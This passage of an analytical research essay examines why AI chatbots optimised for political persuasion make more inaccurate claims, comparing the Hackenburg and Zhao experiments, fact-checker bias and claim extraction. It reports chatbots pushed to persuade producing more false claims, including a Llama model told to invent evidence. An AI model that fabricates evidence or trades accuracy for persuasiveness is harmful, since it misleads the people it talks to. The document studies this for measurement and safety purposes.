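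None of these models had completely run out of true claims. The newer GPT-4o made about ten more accurate claims under the information prompt than under the others, but also eight or nine more false ones. A reader who could tell the true claims from the false ones would have learned more from the longer list.

### Problems with the averages

Multiplying the average error rate by the average number of claims gives only a rough error count if conversations with many claims are less accurate than those with few. For example, suppose one conversation has 2 claims, both true, and another has 18 claims, 6 of them false. The average error rate is 17% and the average number of claims is 10, which suggests 1.7 errors per conversation, but the true average is 3.

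If models do run out of true claims, conversations with more claims should be less accurate, so the multiplication probably undercounts errors for both the information prompt and the other seven prompts. The other seven are especially varied, averaging from 2 to 13 claims in the third experiment. Undercounting their errors would make the marginal error rate look too high, while undercounting errors under the information prompt would make it look too low. The published averages don't show which effect is larger.

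A separate problem is that the accuracy figures leave out conversations with no claims. Judging by the sample sizes in the supplement, this removed about a quarter of the third experiment's conversations under the other prompts and almost none under the information prompt, so the two remaining sets may differ. For example, a chatbot with little evidence on an issue might make no claims under an ordinary prompt, and its conversation would be excluded from the average. Under the information prompt it would make claims anyway, perhaps inaccurate ones. Those would lower average accuracy even if accuracy stayed the same in every conversation that would have contained claims under both prompts.

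This could explain the whole fall for the older GPT-4o in the third experiment. If a quarter of its conversations under the information prompt were of this additional kind, they would need to be about 70% accurate, which is quite plausible, to bring the average down from 90% to 84%. It can't explain most of the fall for the newer GPT-4o, because the additional conversations would have to be less than 20% accurate.

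The most serious difficulty is that the information prompt may have replaced claims as well as added them. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the conversations, and its grades indicated that the models mostly used the strategy in their prompts. A chatbot that tells a story about a struggling tenant and one that cites housing research will probably make different claims from the first message. If the newer GPT-4o replaced all its usual claims, about 38% of its 27.8 new ones were false. If it kept the usual 9.4 and added to them, 22% of the originals and 46% of the additions were false. Both cases give the same total of 10.5 false claims, so the averages can't show which one happened.

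### Choosing persuasive replies

The second experiment tested two ways of making Llama 3.1 more persuasive: supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, and using a reward model to choose replies. The experiment used versions with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and each chatbot had one method, both or neither.

The reward model chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn in this experiment, and among 20 in the third. The researchers trained it on past conversations cut off after the first turn, the second and so on. From each partial conversation, it learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next message, which helped keep it from memorising the training conversations.

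Choosing replies this way made the Llama chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive. They also made 1.15 more claims per conversation, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Conversations in that experiment averaged about five claims. If the unaided Llama chatbots also averaged about five, and a quarter of those were false, roughly 37% of the extra claims were false.

That effect is smaller than the one the information prompt had on the closed models, but it shows that accuracy can fall without anyone asking a model for more facts. The reward model changed neither the chatbot nor its instructions. Accuracy fell because of which candidates the system sent, and because each choice then became part of the conversation that the chatbot was continuing.

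The reward model may have scored replies with more claims higher, and the chatbot may have had to use weaker claims to fill them. Or the reward model may have given higher scores to bold, specific claims, which are more often wrong. Comparing chosen and rejected candidates with equal numbers of claims would help to separate these explanations. If the chosen ones were less accurate, the reward model must have been giving higher scores to the kinds of claims that are more likely to be wrong.

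The method did much less for the closed models. In the third experiment it added only 0.3 claims per conversation, and accuracy also barely changed, falling by 0.3 points. Both differences could be due to chance. Persuasion rose by 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write candidate replies that are more alike, which would give the reward model less to choose between.

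### Training on persuasive conversations

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the accurate share of the Llama chatbots' claims by 4.9 points. The chatbots also made 0.4 more claims per conversation and were 0.3 points more persuasive, though the difference in persuasiveness could easily be chance.

So the share of accurate claims doesn't always fall when the number of claims rises. This is only weak evidence against facts exhaustion, because the increase was small (0.4 claims) and the training also changed the model. But it shows that training can raise accuracy without making a chatbot make fewer claims.

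The source of the training examples may explain the improvement. The researchers removed conversations with the six least persuasive models in the first experiment, then kept the quarter of the rest in which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their starting opinions and backgrounds predicted. GPT-4o probably wrote most of these examples, because it had conducted that experiment's entire second round of conversations. It was also more accurate than the large Llama, at 85% versus 74% in the first round. A Llama model that learned to argue like GPT-4o might pick up some of its caution about what to claim.

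Fine-tuning might also have taught the chatbots more well-supported claims about the topics they were tested on. The second round of conversations and the later test drew on the same set of political positions, so the training examples probably included several conversations about many of the positions the chatbots then argued about. Testing the trained chatbots on new positions would help show whether they had learned facts or a way of arguing.

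### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI's own training made a much larger difference than either of these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o as models of the same size that differ only in post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its claims were 12.5 points less accurate. For comparison, they estimate that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 1.6 points of persuasiveness, and that giving a model information about the person it is talking to adds 0.4 points.

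The newer version was less accurate than the older one even at a similar number of claims. In the table of models, the older version made 10.9 claims per conversation under the information prompt and was 84% accurate, while the newer version made 9.4 under the other seven prompts and was 78% accurate. The number of claims therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the newer version's lower accuracy, though it did make about two and a half times as many claims as the older one under the information prompt and about three times as many under the others.

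If the two versions learned the same facts in pretraining, they should have a similar number of well-supported claims to draw on. But a larger share of the newer version's claims were false, even though it made slightly fewer claims overall and wasn't given the strongest prompt for little-known facts. It seems more likely that post-training changed which claims the model tends to make than that it ran short of true ones.

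The comparison isn't exact, because the newer version's average combines conversations with very few claims and conversations with many. OpenAI may also have made changes the researchers couldn't see, including to what the model knew. Even so, this is the best evidence in the experiments that something besides running out of true claims lowers accuracy.

### The most persuasive conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt and training method. They trained a statistical model to predict how far each combination would move opinions, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4.

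The chatbots in those conversations made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The 16.0% is lower than the 19% of all claims that the fact-checker rated inaccurate, probably because it leaves out the first round of conversations, which included the weakest models. By the same calculation as before, errors rose from about 0.9 to 6.8 per conversation, and the marginal error rate was about 35%.

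The 500 conversations came from the most persuasive combinations, while the averages cover many models and prompts. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from which models were in each group, so the marginal rate doesn't describe a single model pushed to say more.

The figures for the most persuasive conditions changed slightly before publication. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 22.1 claims and 29.7% inaccuracy, which implies a marginal inaccuracy rate of about 34%. The accuracy figures for the information prompt and both training methods are the same in the preprint and the accepted manuscript. The final study appeared in Science on 4 December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

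### Whether false claims were more persuasive

Persuasive chatbots might make more false claims because falsehoods persuade. A chatbot can invent a statistic that suits its argument exactly. If this is the reason, training a chatbot to persuade would favour false claims directly, and accuracy would fall even if the chatbot still had true claims to make.

The researchers tested whether inventing evidence increases persuasion by telling the large Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. This instruction lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Inventing evidence therefore had no detectable benefit, but the test was weak because accuracy changed so little.

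Explicit permission to lie reduced accuracy by less than the information prompt did in any of the closed models. If a demand for evidence lowers a model's standard for making a claim, permission to lie should lower it further. However, the large Llama model may not have followed much of the instruction to lie, and the researchers didn't test that instruction on GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, where the information prompt had larger effects.

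Across all the randomised conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the experiments, after accounting for the total number of claims. In the third experiment, an additional accurate claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.31 points, and an additional inaccurate one with a gain of about 0.01. For example, Grok-3 made far more claims than any other model under the information prompt, but it moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 15.5 for GPT-4.5.

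This comparison is between conditions, so it can't establish how any single false claim affected anyone. Weak models, for instance, may be inaccurate and also unpersuasive for reasons unrelated to their errors. But together with the test of fabrication, the comparison suggests that the errors were a by-product of making many claims, or of making the kind of claims the methods encouraged. Facts exhaustion predicts this, but so do most rival explanations.

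### Exhaustion or a different sort of claim

The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they can be confident that the information prompt caused both the increase in claims and the fall in measured accuracy. For the newer GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, measured accuracy fell too far for a constant error rate to fit well, unless the fact-checker was much harsher on conversations with many claims.

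The reason for the higher error rate is less clear, because the information prompt changed several things at once. It led models to make more claims, but it also called for little-known facts, specific studies and an authoritative tone, and following any of these instructions might have lowered accuracy. The results across the four closed models favour the explanation that models ran out of true claims, while those for the two versions of GPT-4o suggest that a model's willingness to make doubtful claims also matters. Both causes could easily affect the same conversation.

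Two more prompts would have helped identify the cause of the drop in accuracy. One could have asked for little-known facts and specific studies but limited the model to ten claims. If accuracy had still fallen to around 62% for the newer GPT-4o, the number of claims could hardly have been responsible. The other could have asked for thirty claims but allowed familiar facts and general statements. If accuracy had fallen just as far, the demand for obscure and specific evidence would no longer be a good explanation.

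The researchers could also use the existing conversations to compare the accuracy of the first message with that of the sixth. If the information prompt lowered accuracy just as much in the first message, when the chatbot had used only a few claims, then a shortage that builds up over the conversation couldn't be the main cause. If the first messages were nearly as accurate as usual and the later ones much worse, that would considerably strengthen the case that the chatbot was running out of true claims.

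## Whether fact-checking is harder on dense messages

Another possible explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the automatic fact-checker was more likely to reject true claims if they were obscure, and chatbots may make more obscure claims when pushed for evidence. Comparing the accuracy of early and late messages wouldn't rule this out, because the later claims may be more obscure.

### How well the checker matched professionals

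Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked claims with a search-enabled version of GPT-4o, which gave each claim a score from 0 to 100, a short justification, and links to any sources it had used. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate.

To validate the automatic counts and scores, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count and score the claims in 198 messages. Their results correlated with the automatic ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, which is high for a task on which people often disagree.

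A high correlation doesn't rule out bias, though. It shows that two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a checker that scored every message 20 points too low could still correlate perfectly with the professionals. A checker that scored messages with two claims accurately and messages with eight somewhat too low could also correlate highly. The choice of messages probably raised the correlation too, because the researchers spread them evenly across the accuracy scale, and correlations tend to be higher when scores vary more.

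All 198 messages in the validation came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some were dense, with as many as ten claims, compared with an average of about four per message from the March 2025 version under the information prompt. But the validation didn't include the densest conditions in the experiments, which used the March 2025 version, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Accuracy also fell furthest for these models, and their claims may have been harder to look up.

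### Scores of exactly 50

A search may find nothing about a claim because the claim is false, or because few people have written about the subject. The checker has to give a score either way, and 50, the middle of the scale, is a natural choice when it can't tell. Only scores above 50 count as accurate, so a claim that scores 50 counts as an error.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reran the same pipeline in August 2026 on their own chatbot's 12,681 claims, of which 545 scored 50 or below:

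| Score | Claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 241 |
| 1–20 | 8 |
| 21–49 | 12 |
| Exactly 50 | 284 |

More than half of the supposed errors have a score exactly at the cutoff. Counting them as errors gives an error rate of 4.3%. Setting them aside leaves 261 errors among 12,397 claims, or 2.1%.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr call these claims borderline but don't explain why they scored 50. The scores of 50 look like a separate verdict of "undecided", though this is a guess. Only 12 claims scored between 21 and 49, and one would expect more in that range if the claims at 50 were just the least convincing of many doubtful ones.

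The 2025 checker may also have given many scores of 50. If half of the newer GPT-4o's low-scoring claims were undecided under every prompt, setting them aside would lower its error rate from 38% to about 23% under the information prompt and from 22% to about 12% under the others. The information prompt would still nearly double the error rate. The rise would disappear only if more than three-quarters of the low scores under the information prompt were undecided, compared with half under the others.

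Hackenburg and colleagues got much the same results when they averaged the raw scores instead of counting the claims that scored above 50. This doesn't rule out that dense messages are harder to fact-check, because a true claim that scores 50 instead of 95 lowers the average as well.

### Where the evidence comes from

How often a fact-checker finds no evidence about a claim depends on which sources it searches. Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic evaluators on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page. SAFE runs five Google searches per claim by default. Zhao and colleagues' own evaluator, BAFE, starts with a Wikipedia page and runs one Google search for any claim the page doesn't support. Three people with full access to the internet judged the same claims, and their majority verdict was treated as correct.

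| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, which contains too little information. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore marked this as an error because the evidence is on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

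Mistakes like this could easily become more common as a biography gets longer. The first few sentences mostly cover things the person's own page would mention, while later ones are more likely to bring in films, employers and colleagues, which have their own pages. A checker limited to one page could therefore report falling accuracy for a model whose claims were all true.

More searching doesn't fully solve this. SAFE ran five times as many searches per claim as BAFE, but its verdicts matched people's less often. Zhao and colleagues think this is partly because search results are short snippets with little context. BAFE has limits too, since it counts a claim as an error when neither Wikipedia nor Google supports it. Its verdicts differed from people's on about 11% of claims, which is a lot compared with the length effects it was later used to measure, which were only a few percentage points.

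Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the same biographies first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Measured accuracy fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

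*LLMPEDIA* shows how this interacts with obscurity. GPT-5 mini wrote an encyclopedia article, then articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on outwards. A checker compared the claims in a sample of articles with Wikipedia's article on the same subject, where there was one:

| Distance from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
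| 6 links | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The error rate rises from about 15% to 44% if missing evidence counts as an error, but stays at about 1% if only refuted claims count.

*LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model did not make more false claims about the more distant subjects. But made-up claims about obscure subjects can also go unrefuted, so even if every verdict in the table is right, the true error rate at six links could be anywhere between 1% and 44%.

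### Audits of automatic checkers

Amatya and colleagues also audited their checker, VeriScore, which compares each claim with ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, their labels matched VeriScore's verdicts on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so by their judgement about a third of the apparent errors were not errors.

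In other tests too, automatic checkers' "supported" verdicts seem fairly trustworthy, and their "unsupported" verdicts much less so. Smith and colleagues' reference checker disagreed with people only over real papers that it couldn't confirm. In *LLMPEDIA*'s test on Wikipedia evidence, the automatic checker refuted 33 of 99 claims, while a human annotator refuted 24.

(People are an imperfect yardstick as well. The two researchers in the VeriScore audit gave the same label to only 78% of the claims.)

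Checkers can also disagree widely with each other. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. One found 28.8% unsupported and the other 11.0%, and only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks. Yet both checkers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance, at 37.5% and 13.5%, and their rankings of subjects generally differed less than their rates.

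This is mildly reassuring about the persuasion experiments, where the comparison between prompts matters more than the exact rates. But if all automatic checkers make more mistakes on obscure claims, they could agree about which prompt is less accurate and still be wrong.

Political claims may be especially hard to check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested language models on claims from the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The models performed well with a curated database of fact-checks, but their results with ordinary tools, including web search, led the researchers to advise caution. Finding good evidence seems to be a bigger obstacle than judging it. However, PolitiFact mostly checks claims that someone thought worth disputing, so they are probably harder to check than a chatbot's typical claim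 about housing.

Some models often decline to give a verdict when they are allowed to. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models labelled 61,514 claims true or false, or gave no verdict. Llama 3.1 70B gave no verdict on about 26% of the claims and Mixtral 8x7B on about 37%. Both are older models, and GPT-4o with web search may well be more decisive. But the persuasion pipeline turned every verdict into either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so any indecision would not show in the results.

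### Splitting sentences into claims

The error rate also depends on how the pipeline divides text into claims. For example, a chatbot might write, "A 2021 study of 3,000 tenants in Leeds found that rent control cut evictions by 12%." An extractor might treat this as one claim or split it into separate claims about the study's existence, date, size, location and result.

| What is wrong | As one claim | As five claims |
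|---|---|---|
| Only the 12% figure | 1 of 1 false | 1 of 5 false |
| The whole study is invented | 1 of 1 false | 5 of 5 false |

Splitting claims more finely makes a single wrong number look less serious, because it appears alongside four true claims, but makes an invented study weigh more heavily, because it counts as five errors instead of one. The information prompt called for specific studies, so either effect could be larger in its conversations. Which effect is larger depends on whether the models mostly got details wrong or mostly made up sources.

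Extracting claims often involves more than splitting sentences. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in which a small Llama model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing dates and comparisons, adds background, and finally revises each claim to make it checkable. The model could introduce an error at any of these steps, and the checker would then count the error against the original text.

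The results aren't very stable either. When Amatya and colleagues ran their extractor twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Their two annotators also agreed that 24 of the 300 items it extracted were not claims.

In the persuasion experiments, GPT-4o extracted claims from one message at a time. A chatbot might, for example, name a housing scheme in its second message and write in its sixth that "the scheme cut costs by 12%". If GPT-4o didn't see the earlier messages, the checker would receive a claim about an unnamed scheme and might fail to confirm it even if it was true.

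Some biases work in the other direction, because VeriScore counts true statements even when they are repeated or irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, accuracy fell by 4–7 points on biographies and by 11–15 points on a broader set of factual requests. A chatbot that pads its messages with true but irrelevant facts could therefore look more accurate as it makes more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told their extractor to skip obvious facts, which probably removed some of this padding, though not lesser-known irrelevant facts.

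### How biased the checker would have to be

A simple model shows what kind of bias could produce the fall in accuracy. Let $t$ be the share of claims that are really true, $s$ the chance that the checker passes a true claim, and $f$ the chance that it passes a false one. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every prompt, the measured difference between two prompts is $(s-f)$ times the true difference. The checker's errors then make a real fall look smaller. To make a fall appear where there is none, the checker would have to reject true claims more often, or pass false claims less often, under the information prompt.

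Suppose that 90% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were true under every prompt, and that the checker passed 5% of the false ones. The checker would then have to reject 32% of true claims under the information prompt to produce the measured accuracy of 62%, and 14% under the other prompts to produce 78%. Under the same assumptions, it would have to reject 51% and 19% of Grok-3's true claims to produce that model's measured accuracies of 45% and 73%.

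The figures for GPT-4o are conceivable. The share of claims without enough evidence rose by more than that in *LLMPEDIA*, although its checker had only one Wikipedia article per subject, while the persuasion checker could search the web. It is much harder to believe that a checker with web search rejected half of Grok-3's true claims.

The 2026 rerun is also evidence against a very large bias. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot the same information prompt, and more than 95% of its claims passed. Asking for little-known evidence evidently doesn't always produce claims this checker can't confirm. But their chatbot made about two claims per message, half as many as the newer GPT-4o did in 2025, and those claims may have been easier to look up. The checker also searched the web more than a year later, when more evidence may have been online.

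The checker probably exaggerated the fall in 2025 without creating it, at least for the models whose accuracy fell most.

### A test with human checkers

Researchers could measure the bias directly by asking people to check claims from the first and last messages of conversations under the information prompt, without showing them each claim's position or automatic score. The researchers would match early and late claims, for instance by pairing a late statistic about rents with an early one. The fact-checkers would need a third verdict for claims they couldn't settle, and enough time to follow those up in official data or by asking the cited researchers.

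The important comparison is between how often the automatic checker rejected early and late claims that people found to be true. If the two rates were similar, the checker would not explain a fall in accuracy over the conversation. A second sample, matched between prompts instead of positions, would apply the same test to the fall that the 2025 experiments reported. About 80 true claims from each group would be enough to detect a difference as large as 14% versus 32% four times out of five.

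Hackenburg and colleagues could also use their existing data to count how many claims scored exactly 50 under each prompt. Because they spread their 198 validation messages evenly by number of claims, they could see whether the automatic scores fall further below the professionals' scores as messages become denser.

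## Experiments that change only the length of a response

The information prompt changed both the number and the kind of claims a chatbot made, so either change could explain the prompt's effect on accuracy. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by asking GPT-4o for shorter and longer accounts of the same subjects, in a task that involved no persuasion. They then tested facts exhaustion directly against two of the competing explanations.

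### Longer accounts of the same subjects

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and descriptions of 140 other subjects, from the Crab Nebula to the Boston Tea Party. The researchers requested about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on each subject and changed nothing else in the prompt. They always asked for detailed text with only accurate information and no disputable claims.

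The researchers checked the claims in each text with BAFE, their evaluator based on Wikipedia and Google. In the biographies, about 94.5% of claims were accurate at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, accuracy fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. Accuracy may have fallen less for these subjects because GPT-4o can make more well-supported claims about the Fields Medal than about a minor actor, but the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

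To estimate the marginal error rate, suppose that claims increase in proportion to words and that each longer text keeps all the facts in the shorter one. A 500-word biography then has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and the rate among the extra claims is

$$\frac{5 \times 9.5\% - 5.5\%}{5 - 1} = 10.5\%$$

compared with 5.5% for the first 100 words. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives 3.4%, compared with 1.9%. In both cases the added claims were nearly twice as likely to be wrong. Even so, about nine in ten of the claims added to the biographies were accurate, so GPT-4o was far from running out of true things to write.

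The assumption about claims and words hardly affects the result. If the longest biographies had only three times as many claims as the shortest, the marginal error rate would be 11.5%.

The rate also rises early and then stays nearly level, at about 10.1% for the second hundred words and 10.6% for the next three hundred. These figures look more like a small core of very safe facts, such as a person's nationality and profession, followed by many claims that are about equally reliable. If the claims became steadily less reliable, the rate should keep rising.

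Accuracy followed a similar pattern within a single biography. In another of the experiments, 97.1% of claims in the first sentence were accurate, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first. This is good evidence that GPT-4o opens with its safest claims, as facts exhaustion requires. But the usual format of a biography would produce that order even if the model had no signal of what it knows well.

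### When a longer text changes the facts

The other assumption, that longer texts keep the shorter texts' facts, is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their argument with biographies of an Indian judge, Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version dates his appointment as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to February 2010, but the 200-word version incorrectly dates it to 2009. Zhao and colleagues treat the false date as an example of the speculative detail a model adds when it has to write more.

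But the shorter version already included the appointment, with the right date. GPT-4o gave 2009 again at 300 and 400 words, then returned to February 2010 at 500 words and added the exact day. The error was therefore in a fact the model could also get right, rather than in a new fact it was less reliable on.

The three shortest versions date Kakru's earlier appointment to the Jammu and Kashmir High Court to 1997, the 400-word version to 7 March 1994, and the longest to 7 July 2000. These dates can't all be right. GPT-4o used the extra space partly to be more precise about something it had already mentioned. This is an example of the "riskier kinds of claim" explanation, even though GPT-4o wasn't asked to be precise.

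One biography can't show how often this happens. If it is common, the 10.5% combines errors in added claims with new errors in claims the shorter response also made, and only errors in added claims fit facts exhaustion well. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the accuracy of facts that appear at both 100 and 500 words. If those facts were equally accurate at both lengths, the fall in accuracy would have to come from the added facts.

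### Whether one error led to another

To see whether early mistakes cause later ones, Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each unsupported claim, and calculated the correlation between claims $k$ places apart:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_t d_t\, d_{t+k}}{\sum_t d_t^2}$$

Here $d_t$ is the entry for claim $t$ minus the average entry in that biography. The top sum runs over every pair of claims $k$ places apart, and the bottom sum runs over every claim. For neighbouring claims, the correlation was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, so an unsupported claim was slightly more likely right after another unsupported claim. For claims further apart, the correlation was close to zero.

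Some of that link may come from how the evaluator splits sentences into claims. One false detail in a sentence may make two neighbouring claims wrong, even though the model made only one mistake.

The same result limits how steeply facts exhaustion could reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of thirty claims, where errors gather towards the end without causing one another, the correlation would be about 0.11 for neighbouring claims and about 0.05 for claims five places apart. The correlation in GPT-4o's biographies didn't fade gradually like this, so their accuracy probably didn't fall nearly that steeply. This test couldn't detect a gentler fall. If the error rate were 5.5% in the first fifth of the claims and 10.5% in the rest, the correlation would rise by only about 0.005.

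Zhao and colleagues also planted errors. They took the first sentence of each biography, had a model introduce small mistakes into it, and asked GPT-4o to continue from either the original or the altered sentence:

| | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy of everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

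The planted errors barely affected the next sentence and had no visible effect on the text as a whole. In one case, the altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, but GPT-4o's next sentence was about his talk show in Cleveland.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. But the instructions called for minor errors that left the main point intact, such as a wrong date or place. Little else in a biography depends on someone's exact date of birth. By contrast, a chatbot that invents a housing study also has to invent its sample size, authors and findings. Later work, including *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, finds that errors do spread within an answer.

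### A change of topic

To test the long-context explanation, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early or personal life and varied from about 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in about 200 words, and the researchers checked only this section.

The length of the first section made almost no difference to accuracy in the career section. When the first section covered early life, career accuracy went from 92.50% after about 100 words to 92.26% after about 400. When it covered personal life, accuracy rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. A few hundred words of earlier text therefore don't seem to matter, but the test doesn't rule out an effect in longer conversations. The unrestricted chatbot in the 2026 persuasion experiments wrote nearly 300 words a reply, and at that rate a chatbot passes 500 words in its second message.

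The experiment that best supports facts exhaustion kept each response at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a single part of a person's life. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each of two parts. The researchers combined the responses so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts.

Accuracy was higher with two topics for every pair they tried, by between 2.25 and 2.86 points:

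| Topics | 400 words on one topic | 200 words on each of two | Marginal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% | 16% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% | 20% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the error rate for the second 200 words on a topic, under the same assumptions as before. The error rates for the first 200 words were about 12% and 15%.

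GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write more about each topic, as facts exhaustion predicts. Long context and the choice of topics can't explain the difference, because the responses were equally long and both conditions covered the same topics. Error propagation could contribute if a new topic interrupts a run of errors, but the results with planted errors suggest that this effect is small.

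Models also seem to run out of true claims faster on narrower topics. Going from 200 to 400 words on one part of a person's life lowered the score by at least 2.25 points, while going from 200 to 500 words in an ordinary biography lowered it by 1.7. A model that can choose from someone's whole life has more facts it is likely to get right.

### What the topic experiment leaves open

Asking for 400 words on somebody's childhood might make GPT-4o less accurate from the first line, rather than only after it has used its best claims. Zhao and colleagues report only the accuracy of whole responses, but comparing the two halves of each 400-word section would help show which happens. If the model runs short of true claims as it writes, the first half should be about as accurate as a 200-word section on the same topic, and the second half should be less accurate.

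There is some evidence that pushing a model to produce more can lower its standard for answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined what happens when models spend longer reasoning before they answer short factual questions. When a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, used more reasoning effort, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. Most of the added errors came from a greater willingness to answer. (The study varied the reasoning, and not the length of the answer, so it is only an analogy.)

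The small size of the effects also makes measurement error a bigger worry here than in the persuasion experiments. Even if the biographies were equally accurate at every length, BAFE could produce the whole fall from 94.5% to 90.5% by rejecting only about 4% more of the true claims in the longest texts. For the topic experiment, about 3% would be enough. BAFE's verdicts differ from people's often enough for a bias of that size to be possible, particularly if later claims are more obscure. The check against human judgement covered 18 responses and did not compare early claims with late ones.

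Some of the measured errors may also be padding. One 400-word account of the actor Doug Sheehan's early life includes the claim that growing up in Southern California exposed him to the entertainment industry from a young age. That might well be true, but no source is likely to confirm it. A model that pads has arguably run out of solid facts, so padding supports the hypothesis in one sense, though vague filler harms a reader less than an invented statistic.

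Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested length mainly on GPT-4o and couldn't look inside it to see what it knew. They used a version from August 2024, which is now old. They call facts exhaustion the primary cause of the fall in accuracy. For this model and these biographies, their results support that explanation over error propagation and long context, but they didn't test whether longer requests lead to riskier claims or a lower standard for every claim.

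### Why accuracy fell further in the persuasion experiments

Accuracy fell by 4 points in the biographies and by 16 when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the information prompt. Much of this gap comes from comparing different models. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an August 2024 version, which apparently wrote the biographies. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points in one experiment and about 9 in another.

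The gap nearly disappears when each rise in the error rate is a multiple of where it started:

| Model and task | Error rate | Rise | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 version, other subjects, 100 to 500 words | 1.9% → 3.1% | 1.2 points | 1.6 |
| August 2024 version, biographies, 100 to 500 words | 5.5% → 9.5% | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| August 2024 version, information prompt, third experiment | 10.5% → 15.6% | 5.1 | 1.5 |
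| March 2025 version, information prompt | 22% → 38% | 16 | 1.7 |

So the larger fall in accuracy in the persuasion experiments may mostly reflect a higher starting error rate. If political argument is a harder subject than biography, and the newer version makes doubtful claims more readily, the same proportional increase in errors would lower accuracy by many more points. The similar multiples could be a coincidence, though. The biographies became about five times as long, while the chatbots made roughly three or four times as many claims, and Grok-3's error rate doubled.

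Several differences between the experiments would raise the starting error rate, the size of the rise, or both in the persuasion experiment. The biography prompt asked for accurate and undisputed facts, while the information prompt asked for facts the reader was unlikely to know. The persuasive chatbot could use only part of what it knew, because it had to support one side. It also had less room to pad, because it was supposed to supply data and named studies. Hackenburg and colleagues left very obvious facts out of their count, while the biography count included facts such as nationality and profession.

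An experiment could separate these differences by starting with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and changing one thing at a time. GPT-4o could first write neutral responses of 100 to 500 words about housing policy, then one-sided responses of the same lengths, then one-sided responses with a request for little-known evidence. If accuracy fell steeply only at the last step, the type of claim would matter more than the number of claims.

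### Earlier and later findings on length

Before 2025, researchers had noticed that long answers were less accurate towards the end. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers to check biographies by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI against Wikipedia. The later parts were significantly less accurate for all three. Min and colleagues suggested this was likely because the facts that come first, such as nationality, are more common in the training text, and because early errors affect what follows. Zhao and colleagues used the same 183 biography subjects, and their facts exhaustion hypothesis is close to the first reason.

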